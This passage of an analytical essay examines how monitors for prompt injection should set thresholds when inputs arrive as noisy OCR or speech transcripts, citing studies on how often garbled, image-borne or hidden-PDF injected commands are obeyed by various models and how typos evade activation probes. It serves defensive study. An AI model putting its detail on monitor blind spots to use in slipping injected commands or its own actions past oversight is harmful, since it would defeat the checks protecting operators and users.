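They proved that the best rule is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a monitor flags some inputs with a low ratio and allows others with a higher one. The operator could stop flagging a group of the low-ratio inputs and instead flag a group of the higher-ratio ones that produces the same number of false alarms. The new group contains more attacks because its ratio is higher, so the monitor would catch more of them. Such a swap is impossible only if the monitor flags everything above a single ratio.

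This method still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Holding false alarms at 1% on transcripts puts the threshold at 3.29, where the likelihood ratio is 8.4. An operator who acts at that ratio treats a miss as being as bad as 24 false alarms. Holding detection at 75% puts the threshold at 1.19, where the ratio is 0.94, which makes sense only if a miss is as bad as about 212 false alarms.

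Which way the threshold moves also depends on which error rate the operator holds fixed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors that read the internal activity of AI agents, aims for the highest detection rate within a limit on false alarms. On a noisy channel, that policy raises the threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats missed attacks as the risk and the share of benign inputs that pass as the benefit. An operator who sets a threshold that way would lower it for noisy text, which would flag 28% of honest callers in the running example. Neyman and Pearson left this choice to the investigator. They compared it to deciding how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, which depends on the punishment and the danger of releasing criminals.

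A single false-alarm limit for all traffic can also hide a high rate on one channel. Suppose 90% of inputs are typed messages and 10% are call transcripts, and the operator wants one threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate overall. That threshold is 2.52, and it flags 0.6% of benign typed messages and 4.7% of benign call transcripts, so nearly half of the false alarms fall on callers. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* warns that an overall limit doesn't protect every group, and suggests setting a separate limit for each group with enough data.

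### The information a transcript loses

A better rule for judging transcripts can't make up for the errors in them. In statistics, a garbling is a copy degraded by adding randomness to the original, without using any other information about what the original means. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) showed that any result a decision-maker can achieve with the copy, they can also achieve with the original, however serious each kind of mistake is.

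In the running example, halving a typed score, adding 0.5, and then adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.09 produces exactly the distribution of the transcript scores, with averages of 0.5 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Someone who has the typed scores can therefore convert them this way and apply whatever rule works best on transcript scores, so they can always do at least as well as someone who has only the transcript scores.

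Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that with only two possibilities, such as attack and benign, the comparison depends only on the two error rates. At any false-alarm rate, the best rule for the original catches at least as many attacks as the best rule for the copy. In the running example, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best rule catches 75% of attacks with the original and 14% with the copy.

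The result compares the best possible decision rules, and real monitors are rarely that good. A monitor that tends to wrongly flag the names of social groups could do better on transcripts that happen to lose those names than on the originals. Fixing that flaw and giving the monitor the originals would improve its performance further. For a phone call, the original is the recording, which contains pauses and tone of voice as well as words, so even a perfect transcript may be a garbling.

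The noise can depend on what the original input contains, but it must also not otherwise depend on whether the input is an attack. Noise from a bad phone line meets this condition, but the condition fails if an attacker blurs a scan on purpose, because the blur may then be evidence of an attack.

Blackwell's result gives only a partial order, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, so it does not rank every pair of recognisers. A proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that if neither recogniser's output is a garbling of the other's, each is better for some combination of base rate and harm from each kind of mistake. The two versions of Whisper that Zolkepli compared may be such a pair, since one invents more text and the other loses more real speech. An operator would have to know how much harm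 each kind of mistake does before choosing between them.

### When a miss costs much more

As the evidence gets weaker, the best policy gets closer to what the operator would do without reading the input. In the running example, allowing everything is as bad as 8,350 false alarms and flagging everything is as bad as 99,500, so noise should raise the threshold and push the monitor towards allowing. If a miss were as bad as 500 false alarms, allowing everything would be as bad as 250,000, and noise should push the monitor towards flagging.

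*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula for this shift. It gives the distance, in standard deviations, between the best threshold and the neutral point, which is the score at which the likelihood ratio is 1:

$$c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

Here β is the likelihood ratio that the cost rule requires, and d′ is the distance between the two average scores, also in standard deviations. Transcription reduces d′ from 3 to 1.25, so the threshold should sit 2.4 times as far from neutral. It moves up if β is above 1 and down if β is below 1.

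The neutral point itself also falls slightly, from 1.5 to 1.25. The next table includes both effects and keeps the base rate at 0.5%.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold, typed | Best threshold, transcripts | Attacks flagged, transcripts | Benign inputs flagged, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.73 | 4.79 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 16.7 | 2.33 | 3.63 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1.96 | 2.58 | 32% | 4% |
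| 134 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 62% | 17% |
| 500 | 1.19 | 0.37 | 91% | 54% |

Below about 134, the operator should raise the threshold for transcripts, and above that, lower it. Plausible costs fall on both sides. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers a monitor for AI-drafted replies to customers. An error that reaches a customer costs $50, a senior agent's check of a correct draft costs $0.42, and 2% of drafts contain an error. With those figures, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of only 0.41, and the best transcript threshold in the running example would be 0.40. The monitor would then flag 91% of attacks and 53% of benign inputs.

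Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, makes the same argument about the body's defences, such as pain and anxiety. Because a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger can be fatal, a well-adjusted defence often goes off when nothing is wrong. Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without reducing safety. By the same logic, worse information calls for accepting more false alarms.

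The scanned invoice from the opening example probably calls for a lower threshold. A clerk can check the original in a minute, and a payment to the wrong account may cost as much as thousands of such checks. Cutting off a caller mid-conversation is more disruptive, and the attack it prevents may be no worse than a rude remark, so the same company could reasonably raise its threshold for phone calls.

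However, false alarms that each take little effort to check become a burden in large numbers. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network with a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were real. Axelsson expected, but did not measure, that the security officer would stop caring by then. The same is plausible for a clerk who has to check half of all invoices. Once the clerk approves flagged invoices without looking, flags no longer prevent losses, and the calculation that justified the low threshold fails.

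Operators can also miscalculate costs by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan criticises a well-known credit dataset that sets the cost of refusing a bad borrower at 0 and of refusing a good one at 1, even though the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. For a monitor, the cost of a false alarm is the cost of flagging a benign input minus the cost of allowing it. If a clerk already checks every large invoice, flagging one adds almost no cost.

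Because the costs are so uncertain, a single threshold is a poor basis for judging a monitor. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating classifiers across a range of thresholds and base rates. An operator who did this would at least learn whether all the plausible costs lie on the same side of 134.

### Score distributions nobody has measured

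The calculations also assume that the operator knows how benign inputs and attacks score on each channel. Benign scores are easier to learn. An operator who runs 299 benign transcripts through the monitor without a false alarm can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Finding 100 attacks, however, takes about 20,000 randomly chosen transcripts at a base rate of 0.5%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows that its checks on error rates need a minimum number of examples even when a monitor's scores separate the two classes perfectly.

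This is a practical argument for holding the false-alarm rate fixed, which requires only benign scores. In the running example, the resulting threshold of 3.29 leads to only 1% more loss than the ideal one. An operator with a thousand ordinary calls and no recorded attacks can get close to the best policy, provided that a 1% false-alarm rate roughly suits the relative harm of false alarms and missed attacks.

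The scores of benign inputs can change too. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a study of systems that detect intrusions on computers, warns that a threshold set on benign validation data may not produce a stable number of false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar problem at Google, where probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity) trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. A new speech recogniser or a noisier call centre could likewise shift the scores of benign transcripts.

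The bell curves probably also put too few benign calls at the highest scores, because a recogniser that invents violent sentences puts some there. At the rate Koenecke and colleagues found for Whisper in 2023, about 265 of the 99,500 benign inputs would contain invented violent, sexual or demeaning content. If they all scored above 3.63, they would cancel nearly all of the 280 that the best threshold saves compared with no monitor. Raising the threshold further would miss real attacks before it stopped flagging these calls, because the invented sentences may look more like attacks than badly transcribed attacks do.

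### A different base rate on each channel

So far we have assumed that 0.5% of inputs in both channels are attacks. If 1.9% of transcripts were attacks, the cost-minimising threshold for them would be 2.33, the same as for typed text, and there would be no reason to raise it. A voicemail line might attract more fraud than a web form even if no attacker chose it to exploit the noise. A company's scans of its own old ledgers might contain no attacks, so their threshold should be much higher.

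Elkan gives a formula for correcting a monitor's probabilities when the base rate changes. It is equivalent to dividing the monitor's odds by the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones. Suppose a monitor is well calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are attacks, and it gives an input a 0.7 probability of being an attack. At a base rate of 0.5%, the correct probability is 1.2%. To reach the 5.6% at which flagging becomes worthwhile, the input would need a probability of 0.92 on the original scale.

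The formula assumes that only the base rate changes, and that attacks and benign inputs look the same as before. Transcription errors violate that assumption. An operator who moves a monitor from a balanced test set of typed messages to a phone line needs one correction for the rarity of attacks and another for the noise.

Noise also makes the base rate of attacks hard to measure. At a threshold of 3.63, the monitor catches 44 of 500 attacks. An operator who counts only those would conclude that attacks are eleven times rarer than they are, and the cost rule would then put the threshold at about 6. At that threshold, the monitor would catch fewer than one attack in a thousand, which would seem to confirm that the channel is safe. To avoid this, the operator needs people to check a random sample of the calls the monitor allowed.

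## Does a garbled attack still work?

The rule in the last section is based on the assumption that every missed attack does the same harm. But a transcription error that hides an instruction from the monitor may also hide it from the AI agent, and an instruction the agent never follows does little damage. How much an operator can rely on this depends on what the agent reads.

In a shared-transcript design, the monitor and the acting model (the agent or chatbot that responds to the input) read the same transcript. The bookkeeping system from the opening example works this way. If the OCR step turns an attacker's instruction into nonsense, the agent gets the nonsense too.

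In a split design, the monitor reads a transcript while the acting model hears the recording or sees the page. Phone systems that use LiteLLM with a voice model work this way. Errors in the transcript then hide an attack only from the monitor. Similarly, a person threatened over the phone hears the threat even if the transcript garbles it.

### Commands that pass through OCR

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* They planted commands in 191 English sources, including research papers, and asked six models a question about each source, with a system prompt that told the models to treat the source as untrusted. The commands told the model to add a marker after its answer, use an answer format that included the marker, or replace the answer with "You are attacked!". Each source was presented both as plain text and as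 page images, with the same command in both versions. The commands are harmless stand-ins for real attacks, but a model that obeys one has let an outsider control part of its output.

Liu and colleagues also ran the page images for 89 of the sources through OCR and gave the text to one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. This test covered only the marker and format commands.

| What the model read | Commands executed |
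|---|---|
| Original text | 70.96% |
| OCR text | 41.80% |
| Page images | 1.11% |

Commands worked 59% as often in the OCR text as in the original, a drop of 29 percentage points. Correcting the OCR errors inside the commands raised execution by only 3.33 points, which could be chance, so most of the drop has some other cause, perhaps errors in the surrounding text or a change in layout. Liu and colleagues did not test either.

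The corrections made more difference to exact copying. The share of responses that carried out the command and reproduced the marker exactly rose by 14.44 percentage points. An attack that depends on an exact string, such as an account number, is therefore probably more fragile than one that asks for something in ordinary words. If OCR misreads one digit of the attacker's account number, the payment won't reach the attacker, but "mark this invoice as approved" can still work with several misspellings.

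### How much damage can a language model read through?

Some models recover the meaning of badly corrupted text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every character in school maths problems. This breaks up the words as the model receives them. The table shows how many problems three of the models still solved.

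| Model | Clean text | One extra character after each |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% |

Larger models in the same family handled the garbled text better, and scores fell more on longer problems. Telling Qwen3-30B that the text contained meaningless characters, and that it should remove them first, raised its score from 57.5% to 72.8%. An operator who tells an agent to read past transcription errors may therefore also help it read a garbled attack.

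Stronger models can do better still. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) put stray spaces inside words, a common OCR fault. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku solved short maths problems almost as well as they did without the added spaces, even with a space between every pair of letters. They did worse when they had to compare two long documents and list the missing lines. On that task, moderate damage hurt performance more than extreme damage, possibly because a mix of whole and broken words is harder to process than text split entirely into single letters.

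Piryani and colleagues tested models on real OCR output, which neither earlier experiment used. In their historical English texts, about 26% of words were wrong. For six models, the share of responses containing the right answer was 8% to 15% lower, in relative terms, than on corrected text, and the share matching it exactly was 16% to 24% lower. On German texts with a word error rate of 87%, the share containing the right answer fell by 59% to 66%. A planted command should likewise survive ordinary OCR errors fairly often, but much less often when most words are wrong.

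### Discounting the cost of a miss

In a shared-transcript design, the operator can multiply the cost of a miss by the share of attacks that still work. Suppose attacks in the running example lose as much of their force as the commands did in Qwen's OCR test. A missed attack then costs

$$16.7 \times \frac{41.80}{70.96} = 16.7 \times 0.59 = 9.8$$

false alarms. The likelihood ratio that justifies a flag rises from 11.9 to 20.2, and the cost-minimising threshold for transcripts rises from 3.63 to 4.14. At that threshold, the monitor catches 19 of the 500 attacks instead of 44, and false alarms fall from 454 to about 120. If the operator left the threshold at 3.63, the false alarms would cost slightly more than the caught attacks were worth.

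The discount raises the threshold by the same 0.51 however bad a miss is. For the invoices, where a miss might be as bad as 500 false alarms, the threshold would rise from 0.37 to 0.87. The monitor would flag 83% of attacks instead of 91%, and 38% of benign invoices instead of 54%, which would save the clerk a lot of work.

Transcription errors can weaken attacks and still leave attackers better off, because the monitor misses more of them. With the threshold at 2.33, it misses 125 typed attacks and 304 transcribed ones. If transcribed attacks work 59% as often as typed ones, those 304 do as much harm as 179 typed attacks, which is still more than the harm from the 125 it misses when attacks are typed.

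The calculation also assumes that an attack's score is unrelated to whether it still works. But an OCR failure that destroys most of a command should both lower its score and stop it from working, and a transcript that scores highly probably still contains a usable command. Attacks near the threshold would then be more dangerous than the average garbled attack, so 4.14 would be too high.

Lightly garbling a message may hurt the monitor while hardly affecting the acting model, even though both read the same text. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message. Three language models still gave substantively the same response in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the type of message. But for a probe reading the internal activity of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the detection rate for malicious messages fell from 97.4% to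 85.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe missed more than five times as many attacks, most of which probably worked as well as before.

That probe read the model's activity only at the end of the message, close to several of the typos. Probes that read the whole message lost half a percentage point or less, so an operator can avoid much of the problem by using one of these instead.

Garbling occasionally makes an attack more effective. David and colleagues compared responses to harmful requests with and without typos, including some with a typo in every second word. In 294 comparisons, the typos turned a refusal into compliance 15 times and did the opposite 12 times. For requests that a model would normally refuse, an operator can't assume that garbling reduces the harm.

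### When only the monitor reads the transcript

The 0.59 discount doesn't apply in a split design, because it measures how often a model obeys a command in OCR text, and here the agent never reads that text. If the OCR software loses an instruction, the monitor can't detect it, but the agent still sees it on the page. The harm from a miss depends on how often the agent obeys instructions it sees or hears.

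Models tend to obey commands in page images less often than commands in text. The next table shows both attack success rates for the six models that Liu and colleagues tested. Qwen's image rates are higher here than in the OCR test, which used fewer sources.

| Model | Add a marker, text → image | Change the format, text → image | Replace the answer, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
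| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 4% | 62% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 1% | 89% → 7% | 4% → 0% |

Misreading the images doesn't explain the gap. Qwen answered the questions perfectly for 46 sources in both the text and image versions. On those sources, it obeyed the marker command 72% of the time from text and 3% from images. When asked to copy out the commands, Gemini transcribed more than 90% of the marker and format commands on the pages, although it obeyed far fewer. It obeyed all of those commands on the same pages when the user gave it permission to follow any instructions in the source.

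Training seems to be the main reason. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to follow instructions mostly from text, and learn to treat images and speech as things to describe or transcribe. After they trained three models on harmless instructions shown as images, prompt injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. A future agent trained to follow instructions on screens could therefore lose much of its resistance to such attacks. Attacks also succeeded less often as speech than as text, with the success rate against Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus falling from 50.5% for text to 15.8% for audio.

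An operator could count this reluctance as a separate discount, but it would apply equally to sharp and blurry scans. It would also depend heavily on what the attacker asks for. Scaling the harm from a missed attack by Qwen's 1.11% result from page images would put the threshold at about 7.6, where the monitor flags practically nothing. Using Qwen's results on replacement commands, 78% from images against 99% from text, would put it at 3.86.

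The gap can also shrink when attackers try more than one wording. Liu and colleagues tried up to eight prepared commands on each source and counted a success if any of them worked. This closed much of the gap for Qwen and Gemini on the marker and format commands, but the gap remained large for GPT-5-nano. Zhang and colleagues pooled attacks from automated searches and 144 hours of work by human experts, then tried them on an agent doing banking tasks. When they showed the attacks as images, the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

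Noise in the original can weaken the acting model too, but not necessarily to the same degree as it affects the transcript. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), systems that pass OCR text to a language model lost accuracy faster on damaged images than closed models that read the images directly. A monitor that reads OCR text may therefore fail on a blurred invoice before an acting model that reads the image directly does.

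Speech may work the other way round. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared models that take audio directly with language models that read Whisper's transcripts. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, the best transcript-based system lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that depend only on the words. The models that took audio directly lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. The models tested were fairly old, but the result suggests that a very noisy call might confuse a voice agent more than its monitor.

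An acting model can also misrecognise the same words as the monitor's recogniser. In one of Billa's examples, the recogniser Whisper and the audio-input model Ultravox both turned "mountie" into "Amante", so both lost the clue that a question was about Canada. When both make the same error, a split design behaves more like one with a shared transcript.

The opposite can happen with images. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems on pages where some words had their inner letters scrambled. Two traditional OCR programs never restored the original words, while olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model built for OCR, silently restored 58.63% of them. If the monitor uses traditional OCR and the agent's model repairs words like this, the monitor reads a scrambled command and the agent reads a clean one. But not all vision-language models repair scrambled words.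 Gemini-3-Flash restored none.

A monitor and an agent can read different text from the same PDF even without transcription errors, because a PDF can contain embedded text as well as the page that appears on screen. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden prompt injections, notes that a detector reading only the embedded text may miss an attack in the page image, and that one reading only OCR output may miss text hidden in the file. A monitor that reads the same source as the agent avoids this mismatch.

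### One model's discount

The 0.59 figure comes from one small model, two kinds of command and 89 sources. The other five models were not tested on OCR text, and they differed widely even on clean text, where Haiku 5.5 obeyed 2% of the marker commands and Gemini obeyed 94%. If an agent already ignores nearly all injected commands, an operator has little reason to care whether OCR weakens them further.

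Results on clean text don't help much in predicting the discount either. *From Pixels to Pairs* found that OCR errors could change how models ranked at extracting information from documents. The three models in Zhuo and colleagues' table scored almost the same on clean maths problems. But if garbling reduced the success of attacks as much as it reduced each model's maths score, the best transcript threshold would be 3.69 for an agent running on DeepSeek-Reasoner and 5.78 for one running on Llama.

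An operator with a shared-transcript design can measure the discount directly by running test attacks on the agent in a sandbox where it can't make real payments. The agent receives each attack both as clean text and as a transcript from the operator's own OCR software or speech recogniser, and the operator compares how many succeed. The test attacks use several wordings and attempt the kinds of action that would do real damage. Until the operator has run this test, it is safer to apply no discount, especially where a single successful attack would do a lot of damage.

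## Is garbled text itself evidence of an attack?

Noise weakens the evidence in a transcript's words, but it can also be evidence of an attack, because some attackers distort text on purpose. If garbling is much more common among attacks than among benign inputs, the monitor should need less evidence from the words to flag a garbled transcript than to flag a clean one. Garbling is a weaker clue when benign inputs from the same source are often garbled too.

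### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' theorem lets an operator treat the noise and the words as two pieces of evidence:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{noise} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{noise} \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{words} \mid \text{attack, noise})}{P(\text{words} \mid \text{benign, noise})}$$

Suppose the OCR software gives each scan a confidence score, and the operator calls a scan garbled when its score is low. If 30% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs are garbled, the likelihood ratio of garbling is 6. At a base rate of 0.5%, a garbled scan has a 2.9% chance of being an attack before the monitor reads the text. A clean scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74, which lowers its chance to 0.37%.

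In the running example, flagging is worthwhile once the probability of an attack reaches 5.6%, which requires a total likelihood ratio of 11.9. If garbling is 6 times as common among attacks as among benign inputs, it doesn't justify a flag on its own, but the ratio from the words needs to be only 2.0. The best threshold for a garbled transcript then falls from 3.63 to 1.91, which is below the 2.33 for typed text. If garbling is less than about 3.9 times as common among attacks, the threshold for garbled transcripts should stay above the one for typed text.

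The operator has to estimate the last factor in the formula from garbled inputs only. Otherwise, odd wording that has already raised the monitor's score is counted twice. On the transcript curves, a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 6.2, so a garbled transcript with that score has a 16% chance of being an attack. Using the typed-text curves, where the ratio is 90, would put that chance at 73%.

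### Spammers who distorted their own text

Email spam is the best-known case of attackers distorting text to defeat OCR. Around 2004, spammers began putting their advertisements into images so that filters had no text to read. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found that the share of spam with attached images in their own mailboxes rose from 4% between October 2004 and August 2005 to 25% between April and August 2006. Running OCR on the images and giving the text to a classifier cut the share of image spam it missed by up to about half. Spammers weren't yet distorting the text in their images, but the researchers expected them to start.

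They had done so by the time the paper appeared in December 2006. That month, Cosoi (2006), in *The medium or the message?*, listed the tricks the antivirus company BitDefender was seeing, such as random pixels and animated images with noisy extra frames. The noise also made almost every copy of an image unique, which defeated filters that looked for exact copies of known spam. The Register's *Turing test challenges spam filters* (2007) described distorted text in PDF attachments that promoted German penny stocks.

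Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, tested how well distorting the text in images evaded SpamAssassin, a popular open-source spam filter. They attached an image full of typical spam words to 1,779 real spam emails. SpamAssassin's OCR module caught every clean image, but none when the researchers covered the text and background in coloured noise or cut through the letters with thin lines, although people could still read the words. On real image spam, the module caught about 25%.

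Some filters were designed to catch spam despite the distortion. In *Detecting Image Spam using Visual Features and Near Duplicate Detection*, Mehta, Nangia and colleagues (2008) shrank images to 100 by 100 pixels, which made many of the tricks ineffective, and looked for near-copies of known spam. FuzzyOcr, an add-on for SpamAssassin, matched words approximately, so "INVSTORSZ" in the OCR text still counted as "investor", according to Apache's wiki.

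FuzzyOcr also treated some kinds of damage as evidence. Debian Linux distributes sample spam with the program. One sample gets 2.5 points for a corrupted image file, 1.5 for a file labelled as the wrong type, and 8.8 for the spam words in the image. SpamAssassin adds up the points from all its rules, and its default threshold for flagging an email is 5, so the damage alone contributes 4 of the 5 points. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios if the points are proportional to the logarithms of those ratios.

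In *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (2007), Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed looking for the distortion itself. In *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information* (2007), they used two measures, one for broken or merged characters and one for background noise that interferes with the letters. Honest advertisers have little reason to draw lines through their own text, so such distortion was probably strong evidence. It is hard to say how strong, because the SpamAssassin experiments used only spam and the legitimate emails in the 2006 study had no images attached, so neither shows how often a legitimate image would have looked distorted.

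The ratio also depends on the attack. According to both studies, a phishing email has to look as if it came from a real bank, which rules out heavy distortion. Similarly, blur is weaker evidence against an invoice that a clerk will look at than against one that only software reads. The ratio also changes over time. Image spam had almost disappeared by 2008, so a filter that kept its old penalty for distorted images would increasingly have penalised honest people with bad scans.

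### Expected and unexpected noise

FuzzyOcr's points for damage could also get ordinary emails marked as spam. A server administrator, Brave Dave (2007), complained about this in the forum thread *Fuzzy OCR* and removed the filter. Some users decorated their messages with images in Outlook, and the images had the wrong file extension. FuzzyOcr added points for each image, and one email reached 11.1 when the limit was 8. A wrong extension may be unusual in general, but it was normal for these senders, and counting it once per image treated one habit of a mail program as several independent clues.

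An operator should therefore ask whether noise is unusual for its source. Suppose a share *d* of attackers distort their text on purpose. The remaining attacks come out garbled as often as benign inputs from the same source, a share *b*. The likelihood ratio of garbling is then

$$\frac{d + (1-d)\,b}{b} = 1 - d + \frac{d}{b}$$

In the worked example, *b* is 5% and *d* is 26%, so 30% of attacks are garbled. The next table keeps *d* at 26% and changes the source. The shares are invented.

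| Source | Benign inputs garbled | Likelihood ratio of garbling | Chance of attack if garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faxed forms | 90% | 1.03 | 0.5% |
| Photos from old phones | 30% | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| Scans in the worked example | 5% | 6 | 2.9% |
| Digital PDFs | 0.1% | 264 | 57% |

A garbled fax is almost no evidence of an attack. Because 90% of benign faxes are garbled, the ratio for faxes could not exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, even if every attacker distorted their text. With *d* at 26%, the threshold should be lower for garbled text than for typed text only if fewer than about 8% of the source's benign inputs are garbled.

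The formula leaves out that unexpectedly clean text can also be a clue. When An and colleagues tested Whisper on hate-speech recordings, it made about half as many errors on a computer voice as on human ones. A perfect transcript from a line that normally produces bad ones may mean the caller is using a synthetic voice, though some people use one because they can't speak.

Unlike a fax, a PDF exported from a word processor stores its text as characters. The text that software extracts should match the words on the page, and a bad camera can't explain an extra sentence that appears only in the file. But some mismatches are innocent. A searchable scan contains text from an earlier round of OCR, so a few of its characters will be wrong. Different programs can also extract different text from the same PDF. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) ran altered PDFs through several open-source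 programs and found 72 groups of test files from which at least two programs extracted different text. An operator would need to know how often ordinary PDFs mismatch in its own software before treating a mismatch as strong evidence of an attack.

### Testing the evidence in PDFs

*CrackedPDFs* tests how well detectors can use this sort of evidence. It contains 29,322 computer-generated PDFs, and a third of them have a hidden instruction. The instruction may be invisible, white, tiny or off the edge of the page, so the document looks normal to a person. The test set has 973 files with hidden instructions and 1,946 harmless ones.

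| Detector | Evidence used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| XGBoost | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid | Extracted text and PDF structure | 0.960 |

PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught only 25% of the injections. Flagging every file would score 0.5, so the logistic regression learned almost nothing from the PDFs' structure. The hybrid caught 971 of the 973 injections and raised 78 false alarms, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of about 25. In the running example, that would be enough to act on, although only 11% of the flagged files would contain an attack. Odd structure was weak evidence on its own but useful when combined with the words.

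Half of the harmless files were variants of the same documents that carried the injections, included so that a detector could not succeed merely by recognising how the benchmark's files were made. The hybrid's accuracy on these pairs implies that it falsely flagged about 8% of the variants and almost none of the untouched originals. How strongly a flag from the hybrid suggests an attack would therefore depend heavily on what a company's ordinary PDFs look like.

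The test was also easier than real traffic in that all the injections came from one generator. A simple model based on word frequencies scored perfectly, partly by picking up phrases the generator had left behind. The researchers removed the known phrases before training the hybrid.

They also tested the hybrid on kinds of attack it hadn't seen in training. When the instruction was hidden as an acrostic, the hybrid scored the injected file higher than its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. With another method, based on tiny characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1, which suggests that its threshold was wrong for those files. The benchmark excludes scans and OCR, so its results apply to mismatches in digital files, not to ordinary garbling.

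### Whose words come out garbled?

The main objection to treating noise as a clue is that it makes honest people suspects because of how they talk, since recognisers make more mistakes with some people's speech than with others'. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

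The difference was much larger among the worst transcripts. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the recordings of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers. If a monitor treated such garbled transcripts as suspicious, it would flag honest Black callers about 14 times as often as honest white callers. Word choice didn't explain the gap, which was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

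A monitor that measures garbling by how unlikely the words are could also classify a perfect transcript as garbled. "He a pastor" is normal grammar in African American English, but GPT-2, an early language model, gave it a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but not equally. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on Americans reading from the same set of sentences. All nine made the most errors on Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.45% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. Both rates are far below those of 2020, but the ratio between them is larger.

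Whisper large-v3 came close to equal treatment on that test, at 10.25% and 9.42%, but in another test it inserted extra words for Indian accents at ten times the rate it did for US accents. In one case, it replaced a sentence about a man named Boyd with "the 1st day of the 1st day of", repeated over and over. A monitor might well mistake that for an attempt to confuse it.

Newer recognisers aren't reliably fairer. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they measured the gap in error rates between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish versus southern British English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented versus mainstream US English), and it narrowed significantly over time in only two sets. *Evaluating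 Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found unequal error rates even in recognisers that write down sounds instead of words. In one dataset, the rates were highest for speakers in the "Latino" and "Asian" groups.

For some languages, nearly every transcript is bad. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 78.8% for Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers. The character error rate was 30.5%, so how garbled Yoruba transcripts appear depends on which rate the operator uses.

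Scanned documents have the same problem. Tesseract, an OCR program, got about 21% of characters wrong in the scans of historical documents from Uruguay. If a monitor treated garbled text as evidence of an attack, someone whose only proof of birth is a decades-old certificate would look more suspicious than someone with a fresh printout.

### Making allowances for expected noise

One reply is that these people's transcripts are garbled so often that garbling should hardly count against them. The formula for expected noise has this effect. With *d* still at 26%, garbling has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 if 23% of a group's benign calls are garbled, and 17 if 1.6% are.

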